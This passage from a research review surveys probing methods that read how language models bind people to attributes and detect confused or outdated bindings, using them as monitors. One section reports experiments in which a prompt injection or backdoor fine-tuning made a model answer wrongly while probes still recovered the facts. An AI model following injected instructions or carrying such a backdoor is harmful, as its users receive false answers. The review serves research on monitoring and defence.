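Bob's probability is the same. If x₁ and y₁ are both 0.1 or both −0.1, F is 0.505. If they have opposite signs, F is 0.495, and if either is zero, F is 0.5. The mixed derivative is approximately

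(0.505 − 0.495 − 0.495 + 0.505) / (4 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.5

Changing the second coordinates has no effect on F, so H has 0.5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its only important direction is (1, 0), with a singular value of 0.5. The binding similarity of two tokens is therefore 0.5², or 0.25, times the product of their original first coordinates.

| Pair | Dot product of the activations | Binding similarity |
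|---|---|---|
| Alice, Laos | 4 | 0.25 |
| Bob, Laos | 0 | −0.25 |
| Alice, Peru | 5 | −0.25 |
| Bob, Peru | 3 | 0.25 |

Comparing the whole activations would pair Peru with Alice, because their content coordinates happen to be large, but the binding similarity pairs Peru with Bob.

In the real model, Feng and colleagues tested whether the 50 directions affect the answers. They took texts with three names and three countries and swapped only the activations' components along these directions between two names. The model then swapped the two people's countries in its answers. This worked for the third pair too, although they had calculated H from texts with only two pairs. Using random directions never swapped the bindings without also swapping content. Using directions trained to produce such swaps worked between the first two pairs but failed between the second and third.

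### Stories, translations and manipulated answers

Feng and colleagues tested the complete method on Tulu-2-13b, which is based on Llama 2. Each text made six statements, giving the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. They trained the probes on texts that followed a fixed template, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite such texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They used some of these harder texts to set the thresholds of the domain probes, so the method's transfer to them was not entirely from the templates.

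The probes were compared with prompting, which means asking the model for each name and attribute in turn and allowing only answers from the right category. One measure was exact match, the share of texts for which all the statements were right. The other was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct statements by the number of different statements that appear in either the readout or the truth. If the truth contains six statements, a readout with five correct statements and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

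They also made the model answer wrongly in two ways. In the prompt injection setting, the input included an instruction to give wrong answers. In the backdoor setting, they fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly on one kind of input and normally on others.

| Texts | Jaccard, prompting | Jaccard, probes | Exact match, prompting | Exact match, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
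| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Templates, prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Stories, prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Spanish stories, prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

On ordinary texts, the probes score about as well as prompting on the Jaccard index, but they get every statement in a text right much less often. Most of these errors seem to come from the domain probes, which detect the words. On the Spanish texts, the food probe found the right foods only 58 percent of the time. If the four domain probes made their errors independently, all four would be right on about 68 percent of the stories and 35 percent of the Spanish texts. The exact-match scores were not far below that, at 55 and 26 percent. The binding similarity is still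 essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced its 50 directions with random ones, the Jaccard index on the templates fell to 0.33, the score a method would get by assigning every attribute to the same person.

The prompt injection made most of the model's answers unreliable but hardly affected the probes. The backdoor reduced the probes' accuracy, but they still recovered most of the statements, while prompting recovered none. The experimenters caused both failures by changing how the model answers, so the results don't show that the probes would also be right when a model has confused two people on its own.

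The third setting, gender bias, is closer to a natural error. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that stated the genders and occupations of two people. Some texts matched gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. They compared the model's answers about gender with the probes' readout, which was the gender word with the higher binding similarity to the occupation. Both were more accurate on the stereotypical texts, but the difference was much smaller for the readout. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects the model both when it binds the words and when it answers. Comparing the readout with the answer could therefore reveal only the bias that enters when the model answers.

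They repeated the experiments on Llama-2-13b-chat, with mostly similar results.

### A grid for several facts about each person

Propositional probes pair words with people and infer the relation from the type of word. This fails if a text gives both the country where someone was born and the country where they live. For such texts, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* proposes that the activation at each attribute encodes its entity's position among the entities and its relation's position among the relations, both numbered in the order the text introduces them.

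Suppose that Alice was born in Laos and lives in Chad, while Bob was born in Peru and lives in Cuba:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Alice | Laos | Chad |
| Entity 2: Bob | Peru | Cuba |

The activation at "Cuba" would then encode the cell (2, 2). To find these coordinates, the researchers used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the few activation directions that best predict both numbers. Two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers. When the researchers plotted the activations along the top two directions, the attributes formed a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

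Analogy questions such as "Alice is to Chad as Bob is to what?" tested whether the models use this grid. A direct question could repeat wording from the text, so the model might answer by matching the phrase. The analogy requires it to take the relation from one person and apply it to another.

One experiment moved the activation at an attribute to many points on the grid. The attribute's logit was highest when the activation was in the attribute's own cell, and it fell smoothly with distance from the cell's centre. Another experiment shifted the relation coordinate in the question by one place, which lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the neighbouring cell. Large disturbances along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while equally weighted disturbances along random directions had little effect.

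The grid's coordinates remained readable across 13 sentence patterns in which different people had different sets of facts. But the relation axis encodes more than order. Relations with similar meanings, such as two ways of saying that someone dislikes a job, had similar coordinates, so a readout might confuse them.

Directions fitted to one topic, such as cities, often worked poorly on another. Adding the average difference between the activations for the two topics improved the fit considerably. But the researchers calculated this difference separately for each cell, and the cell would not be known in advance when monitoring a new text.

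They also used the grid on texts like those in the gender bias experiment. It identified the right person with an accuracy of 0.95 when the text matched the stereotype and 0.94 when it didn't, better than the average accuracy reported for the Hessian method. This suggests that the binding itself may be less biased than Feng and colleagues concluded. But their models were based on Llama 2 and the grid experiments used newer ones, so the difference may come partly from the models.

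### A readout in words

A more convenient monitor would show what a model represents without needing a fixed list of names and countries. One candidate is the J-lens (Gurnee et al., 2026). For each token in the model's vocabulary, it estimates the direction in the residual stream that, on average, raises that token's output logit. The tokens whose directions are most active at a given position form a short list of words. Together, such directions define what Gurnee et al. call a workspace, which contains only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the activations but strongly affects which concepts the model uses.

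A list of words may not show who does what, though. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace distinguishes them. This kind of binding links a person to a role in an event, so it differs slightly from the binding between a box and its content. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT on 2,400 sentences with pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, and varied the grammar so that word order alone would not reveal the role.

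Linear probes on the full residual stream at the end of the sentence identified a person's role with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989. Removing the workspace before probing made little difference. Probes on the workspace alone reached only 0.573 to 0.587 (chance was 0.5). Probes on a random part of the residual stream with the same number of dimensions did slightly better, at 0.589 to 0.643.

Probes on the full residual stream are highly accurate only for word pairs they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on some pairs and tested them on another pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance. At the person's own token, accuracy was between 0.594 and 0.644 for the full residual stream and between 0.510 and 0.524 for the workspace. The residual stream clearly contains more information about roles than the workspace, but a probe that reads roles for any two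 people would be much harder to build than the first results suggest.

Dawlah and colleagues also steered the models along directions associated with being the one who acts. In both Gemma models, this changed whom the model named, but the effect was no more specific to a person's role in the sentence than the effect of steering along control directions. This is weak evidence that the workspace isn't involved in binding, because the edits may have been too weak. A separate check of the editing method failed in all three models.

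One experiment suggests, however, that at least one model uses the workspace for binding, even though the probes could not read the roles from it. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Accuracy on a control question about professions stayed at 0.920, and removing random directions had almost no effect on roles. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding.

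### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are another way to find concepts in activations without labelled examples. As defined in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), such a network computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where x is an activation and x̂ is a reconstruction of it. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z has more entries than x, but most of them are zero for any one activation. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept.

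In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warned that this approach could miss relations between concepts. Features for Alice, Bob, Paris and London could all be active without showing who lives where.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on artificial facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value. The transformer solved the task perfectly. Its first layer wrote an "address" for each fact by adding an entity vector to a relation vector, and its second layer used the address to find the right value. Linear probes identified the address with 100 percent accuracy, and changing the addresses changed the answers. Sparse autoencoders did not produce clean features for individual addresses, although the transformer still solved the task perfectly when it used their reconstructions.

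*Investigating Relational Composition*, a project write-up that appears to describe the same work, reports the F1 score of the best feature for each value and each address. F1 is 1 if a feature is active in exactly the right cases. In the residual stream after the first layer, these scores averaged 0.958 for values and only 0.195 for addresses.

The autoencoder still preserved the addresses, since its reconstructions contained what the transformer needed. The information was spread over several features, as one might expect if an address is the sum of two parts. The autoencoder also had only 1,024 features, too few to give each of the 1,000 addresses and 100 values its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes another toy model, in which the strength of certain features indicated the order of two inputs. A monitor that recorded only which features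 were active would have missed that order. Both experiments used very small models, so we don't yet know how well autoencoders recover bindings in ordinary language models.

### Few people, fixed lists and no updates

Of these methods, propositional probes come closest to a monitor that lists bindings as a model processes text. But they can detect only words from fixed lists, so a monitor for a coding assistant would need another way to detect file names that aren't on those lists.

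The number of entities is a tighter limit. In texts with three people, the binding similarity did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though exchanging their bindings had worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding and add noise. The confusion between middle entities in long lists would probably make this worse.

Word order also affects the readout. Adding phrases between a name and its country made no difference, but accuracy fell to 44 percent when the text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave Bob's country before Alice's. Guessing would give 25 percent, and pairing purely by order would give zero, so the similarity seems to reflect both order and meaning. In 78 percent of the errors, the algorithm assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76 percent, but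 a general monitor couldn't use this rule, because two people can live in the same country and one box can hold two objects.

The study also contains no texts in which a binding changes. Suppose a version of the algorithm for boxes were applied to a text in which a ring replaces the key in box A. Even if it paired every object with the right box, it would list both the key and the ring as contents of box A, because it never removes a statement or records which one is current.

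## Can a probe flag a confused entity before the model answers?

Feng and colleagues tested their propositional probes mostly on wrong answers that they had provoked, but a monitor also has to catch the mistakes a model makes on its own. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) found that a model's activations can indicate where in a long text the crucial information is, even when the model fails to use it in its answer. Two studies from 2026 looked for a similar gap in bindings, and in both, a probe often found the right attribute just before the model gave a wrong one. In one, comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer detected errors better than the model's confidence did, but not clearly better than the entropy of the model's output, which can be measured without a probe.

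### Eight entities with one task each

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues used a test that can be answered only from the text. Each trial lists eight entities with one task each, in lines such as "engine: repair". The list is followed by 64 random tokens and then a question such as "The task for engine is:". The researchers drew the entities from 47 nouns and the tasks from 25 action words, and made new pairs for every trial. Every task is a single token, and an answer counts as correct if the right task has the highest logit among the 25.

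The experiment covered 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, including Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. Ravulapalli and colleagues ran 600 trials per model, repeated this with three random seeds, and split each set of 600 into three equal parts. On the first part, they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the correct task from the residual stream at the last token of the question. They used the second part to choose the layer where the probe was most accurate, then retrained the probe at that layer on both parts. All the results come from the third part. Testing on the trials used to choose the layer would have overstated the probe's accuracy, because the layer that scores highest out of several dozen does so partly by chance.

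The main measure is the probe's accuracy on the trials that the model got wrong. A probe that recognised the eight tasks in the text and guessed among them would be right one time in eight, so the baseline is 0.125 rather than the 0.04 from guessing among all 25 tasks. Two models made too few errors for this measure. Across the other 14, the probe beat the baseline by 0.196 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.101 to 0.296), which means it identified the correct task in about a third of the trials that the model got wrong.

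The probe was right on 65 percent of OPT-1.3B's errors but did no better than the baseline in two of the weakest models. It was right on errors more often in models that were better at the task, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Perhaps the weaker models often fail to encode the binding at all, but a correlation across 14 models can't establish that.

The researchers repeated the measurement with separately written code on eight models, using four bindings and no random tokens. The probe was right on 47 to 80 percent of the errors, compared with a baseline of 25 percent. In a follow-up, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) report 73 percent for the larger gpt-oss-20B (*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*), but they have not released the code that generated this figure.

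### Changing only the question

A probe could beat the baseline by learning some regularity in the lists, without reading any bindings. To test for this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight entities in turn.

A probe that only detects which tasks occur in the text, or that always returns the last one, gives the same output for all eight questions, so it is right on one and scores 0.125. A probe can score higher only if its output changes with the entity in the question and matches the task listed for that entity.

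The probes beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models, by 0.371 on average. The exception was Pythia-410M, where the probe also scored below the baseline on the model's errors. In the repeat experiment, changing the question made the probes return the new entity's task in 73 to 87 percent of cases and the old entity's task in 10 to 13 percent.

These figures include questions that the models answered correctly. For example, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.978, and that model was wrong only about 2 percent of the time. The control therefore shows that the probes generally read bindings, so they probably also do so when the model is wrong. It can't show which individual errors have a readable binding, since some of the probe's readings on errors will be correct by chance.

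### The signed disagreement score

To turn the probe into a detector, Ravulapalli and colleagues combined its confidence with whether it agrees with the model:

c = p · (2 · 1[probe = output] − 1)

Here p is the probability that the probe gives its top choice. The term 1[probe = output] equals 1 if the probe and the model choose the same task and 0 if they don't. A low c is a warning that the entity may be confused.

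In the box example, suppose the correct answer is "ring" and the probe reads "ring" with a probability of 0.8. If the model also answers "ring", then c = 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8, and the answer looks safe. If the model answers "coin", then c = 0.8 × (0 − 1) = −0.8, and the answer looks very suspicious. If the probe had read "ring" with a probability of only 0.3, the same disagreement would give c = −0.3, a weaker warning.

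The probe's confidence alone would be 0.8 in both of the first two cases, so it could not separate the right answer from the wrong one. It was also a poor detector in the experiment, where raw probe confidence changed the AUROC by only +0.003 compared with the model's own confidence (interval −0.017 to +0.024).

The signed score was compared with three detectors that use only the model's output. Confidence is the gap between the two highest logits among the 25 tasks. Self-consistency is the share of the most common answer in 16 random draws from the model's output probabilities. Entropy is

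H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to task i. It is close to zero when one task has nearly all the probability and highest when all 25 are equally likely.

| Compared with | Average gain in AUROC | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +0.079 | +0.036 to +0.126 |
| Self-consistency | +0.065 | +0.016 to +0.117 |
| Entropy | +0.025 | −0.025 to +0.078 |

The advantage over entropy could be zero or negative, and the average conceals large differences between models:

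| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors | Gain over confidence | Gain over entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.979 | too few errors | +0.025 | +0.084 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.687 | 0.519 | +0.114 | +0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.276 | +0.086 | +0.014 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.535 | 0.653 | +0.209 | +0.205 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.273 | 0.138 | −0.048 | −0.117 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.259 | 0.639 | +0.269 | +0.183 |
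| Pythia-410M | 0.109 | 0.077 | −0.053 | −0.133 |

The signed score beat entropy by more than 0.1 in only four of the 16 models, the same four in which the probe was right on more than half of the errors. Entropy was the better detector in seven models. The probe's usefulness therefore depends on how well it reads a given model's bindings, which a developer could measure on labelled examples before using the probe.

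### Does the detector survive a change of conditions?

A probe is more practical if developers don't have to retrain it for every kind of text. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained probes for six models and kept them fixed while changing the words for the entities and tasks, the filler text, or the amount of interference. After each single change, the signed score still beat the model's confidence in all six models, by 0.100 on average. When they made two changes at once, it still beat confidence in five models. In the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, it was 0.081 below confidence for one combination of changes and 0.149 below for the other.

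These tests compare the score only with confidence, so they don't show whether it would beat entropy under the new conditions. The result for new words is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how a probe that chooses among a fixed set of tasks handles a task outside that set.

A probe can also lose accuracy when the model is updated. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through reinforcement learning on code. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe trained on the original model, but only to 0.792 for one retrained at each stage. Part of the loss therefore came from the old probe no longer fitting the model's activations.

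### Not answering and answering wrongly

*Legible Failures* scores answers using only the logits of the 25 tasks, but a model may output something that is not a task, such as a comma. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from choosing a wrong value.

One of their texts sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, the text asks for KEY1. In another, the same key receives three values in turn, and the question asks for the first. Here the old value is the right answer, and a model that returns the latest one is wrong. There are about 50 candidate words, all single tokens. Two differences between logits classify each error:

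GateGap = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token

ValueGap = logit of the correct value − highest logit of any other candidate

Suppose the correct answer is "apple" and the logits are 6 for "apple", 8 for "banana" and 5 for a comma. GateGap is 8 − 5 = 3, so the model outputs a candidate. ValueGap is 6 − 8 = −2, so that candidate is wrong. If the comma's logit were 9, GateGap would be −1 and the model would output the comma, which Karim and colleagues describe as failing to enter answer mode. A monitor that has a list of possible answers can calculate GateGap while the model runs. Calculating ValueGap requires knowing the correct answer, so it is useful for research but not for detection.

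In the main comparison, where the filler repeated the strongest wrong value 12 times, the models chose a wrong candidate in 54 to 100 percent of their errors, depending on the model and the task. This share varies strongly with the filler. When the filler was a single repeated token, Qwen2.5-3B failed to enter answer mode in nearly all of its errors at a distance of 512 tokens.

The two failures can produce very different monitor readings. In another test, the text assigned one value to one key and then repeated a wrong value in the filler. At a distance of 256 tokens, the right value had the highest logit among the candidates in 91 percent of trials, but Qwen2.5-3B output it in only 24 percent. The scoring rule of *Legible Failures* would have counted most of these trials as correct.

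### A probe accuracy of 74 percent on errors

Karim and colleagues trained linear probes on half of 800 trials and tested them on the trials in the other half where Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong candidate. On the two-variable task with 256 tokens of filler, a probe at the last layer found the correct value in 74 percent of these errors. With 512 tokens, its accuracy fell to 39 percent. On the task with three values for one key, its accuracy was 35 percent with 256 tokens and 12 percent with 512.

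Karim and colleagues compare these figures with the 2 percent expected from guessing among 50 candidates. That baseline is lenient, because a probe that recognised the only two values assigned in the two-variable text and guessed between them would be right half the time. By the standard Ravulapalli and colleagues use, 74 percent is a moderate success and 39 percent is below the baseline. For the other task, the baseline would be 33 percent, so 35 percent is barely above it.

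The question also always concerns the first value, so a probe could have learned to return whichever value came first without linking it to a key. Karim and colleagues did not run a control that changes only the question. Their result shows that the last layer still contains information about the right word when the model chooses another, but it is weaker evidence than *Legible Failures* provides that this information is a binding.

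Karim and colleagues also used activation patching to find which parts of the model produce the wrong choice. They copied activations from runs on texts with random filler into runs on paired texts with the misleading filler. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2b-it, copying the output of late attention layers mostly moved the logits towards the right value, while copying the output of the last MLP moved them away from it. The paper reports the same pattern for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the late MLPs' effects there were small and went in both directions. If late MLPs damage the answer in some models, a probe placed before them could read a better signal than the output contains. In *Legible Failures*, the best layer was indeed between 49 and 92 percent of the way through the model.

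### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues express the gap between the probe and the answer in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let V be the correct value, H the model's activations at the last token, and Y its choice among the candidates. They define

I_avail = I(V; H), I_used = I(V; Y)

and call the ratio I_used / I_avail the routing efficiency. It cannot exceed 1, because the model calculates Y from H. A low ratio means that the activations contain information about the correct value that the choice does not reflect.

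To estimate I_used from the error rate ε, they use Fano's inequality. With M equally likely candidates, it gives

I_used ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). The term log M is the uncertainty before anyone sees the answer, and the other two terms are the most uncertainty that can remain afterwards.

In the experiment with 256 tokens of filler, the model's best candidate was right in 25.5 percent of trials, so ε is 0.745. With 50 candidates, the bound is 3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90, or about 0.45 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe's accuracy of 73.9 percent. The activations therefore seem to contain about five times as much information as the model uses.

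That comparison is only suggestive, partly because the figures cover different trials. The model's figure comes from all trials, while the probe's comes only from errors, where the correct values may no longer be equally likely. Karim and colleagues therefore call the probe's figure a proxy rather than a bound.

Fano's inequality also gives only a minimum for I_used, and a low minimum doesn't show that the model used little information. A model could answer "banana" whenever the right value is "apple", "cherry" whenever it is "banana", and so on through all 50 words. It would never be right, so the bound would be close to zero. Yet anyone who knew the pattern could work out the right value from every answer, so I_used would be at its maximum of 3.91 nats.

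### Is the information missing from the logits?

Comparing a probe with the model on the trials the model got wrong also favours the probe, because the model's accuracy on those trials is zero by definition. Any method that makes different mistakes would get some of those trials right. For a monitor, it matters more whether the probe provides information that the model's full set of logits does not contain.

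Ravulapalli and Chadha constructed a case in which a probe can be right on every error without finding anything the logits lack. Suppose the right answer is either "key" or "ring". The logit of "key" is always 0, and the logit of "ring" is −1 when "ring" is right and −2 when "key" is right. The model always answers "key", so it is wrong whenever the answer is "ring". A probe on the activations could find the right answer on every one of these errors, but so could a simple rule that reads the logits, since −1 always means "ring" is right.

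To test this on a real model, they gave Pythia-1.4B texts with six bindings and trained one classifier on its last-layer activations and another on its logits for 25 candidate tasks. On 193 errors made by the fully trained model, the activation classifier was right 14.0 percent of the time and the logit classifier 18.1 percent. A more sensitive comparison, of the probabilities the classifiers gave to the correct task, also found no detectable difference.

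This was a weak test because both classifiers had only about 20 training examples per task, were tested on new wording, and scored close to the 16.7 percent expected from guessing among the six tasks in the text. It also covered only the last layer. In another experiment on the same model, a probe at a fixed earlier layer found the correct task in 95.3 percent of errors. The earlier layers may therefore contain information that is hard to read from the last layer or the logits, but nobody has compared such a probe with a classifier on the logits in a well-controlled test.

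The cruder rule of taking the model's second choice would not help much, because the correct task ranked second in only 43 of the 193 errors. In a separate set of 400 trials, the fully trained model made 272 errors. The probe was right on 225 of these, and in 147 of those 225 the model gave the correct task less than a one-in-six probability, which is what an even guess among the six tasks would give it. A probe could be most useful for those 147 errors, unless the full pattern of logits reveals them too.

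### Detectors that need no probe

Ravulapalli and colleagues trained their probe on 400 labelled trials, while confidence and entropy involved no training, so part of the probe's advantage may come from the labels rather than the activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with an output measure also fitted to labelled examples, on the same test cases. It made this comparison for a different problem, detecting a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions, and the probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of fitted entropy. The interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the two were indistinguishable.

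*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to a detector that already combines several output measures. Adding them raised the AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596 on two tasks with Qwen and Llama models. All four gains were reliably above zero but smallest on the task where the output measures were already nearly perfect. Neither study tested bindings, but they suggest that the gain of 0.079 over unfitted confidence exaggerates what a probe would add to a well-built monitor.

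Repeated sampling, another popular check, is unreliable when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave at least 95 percent probability. Self-consistency was barely better than chance at finding errors among them, with an AUROC of 0.535 in Mistral-7B and 0.516 in Qwen-8B, while entropy reached 0.686 and 0.732. Entropy is therefore the stronger baseline, and the signed disagreement score did not clearly beat it.

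Karim and colleagues describe a further check that needs no activations. They have a model cite a passage for each step of its reasoning, hide that passage, and ask a second model how probable the step is with and without it. If the passage raises the probability too little to justify the model's stated confidence, they flag the answer. The threshold comes from information theory. For example, if a step would have a probability of 5 percent without the evidence, raising it to 90 percent requires at least

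0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.4 nats

On binding tasks with 2,048 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B got 99.5 percent of the unflagged answers right and 63.7 percent of the flagged ones. On a reading comprehension test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 83.3 and 61.5 percent. The method requires extra calls to a second model, while a probe needs only one small calculation. But the method also works on models whose activations are not accessible.

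### Missed errors and false alarms

The signed disagreement score cannot detect an error when the probe makes the same one, which is likely if the model has encoded the wrong binding or missed an update. In these cases c is positive, and a confident probe makes the wrong answer look especially safe. On a version of the task where a later line overwrites an earlier one, the probe's accuracy on examples the model got wrong was close to the baseline.

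A probe can correctly flag an error even when its own prediction is wrong. Suppose the right answer is "ring", the model outputs "coin" and the probe predicts "pen". The disagreement correctly marks the model's answer as wrong, although "pen" would be useless as a correction. The median accuracy of the probes on errors was only 0.29, so in many models most correct flags could be of this kind. Ravulapalli and colleagues do not report how often the probe and the model gave the same wrong answer, which would show how many errors the score misses.

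False alarms arise when the model is right and the probe is wrong. *Whack a mole with a broken hammer* found that a probe's confidence does little to rule them out, in an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model read artificial records of login sessions in which three failed attempts lock an account. A probe could read most states but could not distinguish two failures from a locked account, and it made such mistakes with 79 to 93 percent confidence. The experimenters then trained two new probes on separate halves of the data, and these agreed on only 34 percent of the cases the original probe got wrong. If the activations had encoded a definite but wrong count, both probes should have found it, so the original probe was probably guessing. The same check could help a binding monitor distinguish a real disagreement from a confident guess.

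Accurate models are also hard to study because they make few errors. Qwen2.5-14B made about four errors in each set of 200 test trials, so the gain of 0.025 over confidence rests on roughly a dozen errors across the three seeds. Ravulapalli and colleagues extrapolate from a correlation they found among weaker models to suggest that accurate models may have the most legible errors, but they could not test this.

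Even a good detector would produce many false alarms on a model that makes so few mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-14B, about 21 would be wrong. A detector that flags 90 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones would catch 19 of these but also flag 98 correct answers, or about five false alarms for every real one. That rate would be acceptable if each alarm only made the model reread the list, but not if it stopped the model's work.

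### One token of warning

The probes in both studies read the activations at the last token of the question, so the warning comes one token before the answer. Editing the activations at that point corrected some of the errors in *Legible Failures*. But if the model had confused two files, the probes would not detect it until someone asked about one of them.

Other probes give earlier warnings, but not about particular bindings. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used only activations from the end of the question to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer factual questions correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trains probes on activations from before the answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the same approach to predict whether a model's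 code will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 when predicting from prompt length.

In these cases the model hasn't started its answer, so the warning can come hundreds of tokens early. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) made a similar prediction after only eight tokens of a model's reasoning. The probe's AUROC was more than 0.21 higher than the 0.59 from entropy and length combined. But such a probe may mostly detect that a question is hard, and it can't show which two entities the model has confused or what the right value would be.

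A probe that detects a specific problem early may also fail to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. A linear probe detected the corrupted text with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. But among the corrupted problems, the same probe was close to chance at predicting which ones the model would get wrong.

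## Can a probe flag an update that the model has missed?

Most of the binding experiments so far used facts that stayed the same throughout the text. In practice facts change, for example when a user moves a deadline or an edit replaces a file's contents. If a model then answers with the old value, a detector that compares a probe's output with the model's answer can catch the error only if the probe doesn't also give the old value. Whether probes can read the new value seems to depend on the model, the task and where in the text they are applied.

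### Old values compete with the current one

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle repeated updates. In their basic task, the model reads a text that gives a variable a value and then replaces that value several times, and it must report the current one. They pad the text with unrelated lines, so a text with many replacements can be exactly as long as one with none. This separates the effect of updates from that of length.

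Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable in question, so almost all the errors in this task were stale bindings rather than misbindings. The other two were other values that appeared in the text. The model chose the most recent old value more often than a random choice among the old values would.

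Larger models handle more updates. With 64 old values, models with about 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o still made errors, although they made none on texts of the same length without replacements. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one in 32 of 36 trials, even when it reasoned briefly before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

Newer models fail when the updates depend on each other. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-build logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of the Opus responses reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state, so the difficulty was working out the state from the history. Some of these errors may be slips in a long calculation, which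 is a different problem from choosing an old value that appears in the text.

In one variant of the logs, an operation takes effect only when a later line confirms it. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions about these logs correctly, compared with 16 of 17 for logs in which each effect is written where it happens.

Multiple-choice questions can hide stale bindings. On ICF-Bench, another test with changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with free answers and multiple choice, but old preferences made up 82.1 percent of its wrong free answers and only 29.4 percent of its wrong multiple-choice answers.

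### A benchmark that labels each error

To study such errors systematically, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory, or CICM. It has four main parts:

| Part | Size | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 1,200 | A user's preferences about meals, music and learning |
| Ledgers | 180 | Single values, parts of records or whole records, in six domains |
| Decisions | 24 scenarios | The constraints on a purchase or schedule, which leave one best action |
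| Operational logs | 40 | The contents of 16 slots over 2,048 handovers |

A program chooses each dialogue's values, the order of the updates and any distracting mentions, and language models supply only the wording. Because the program fixes the correct answer in advance, it can classify each wrong answer as an old value, another variable's value, or something else. It also records where each value occurs in the text, which researchers need for probing and patching.

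In one dialogue, a user says that visual learning works best, and later prefers reading. Near the end, the user mentions that "visual" was an earlier choice that no longer applies. When asked for the user's latest learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual".

Such repeated mentions have a large effect. Guo and colleagues placed the current value far from the question and varied the text between them, with 200 dialogues per condition. When the old value was repeated near the question, Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value in 75.5 to 94.5 percent of dialogues. When the old value was not repeated and another variable was updated just before the question, the model returned an old value in 16.0 percent of dialogues and the other variable's value in 16.5 percent.

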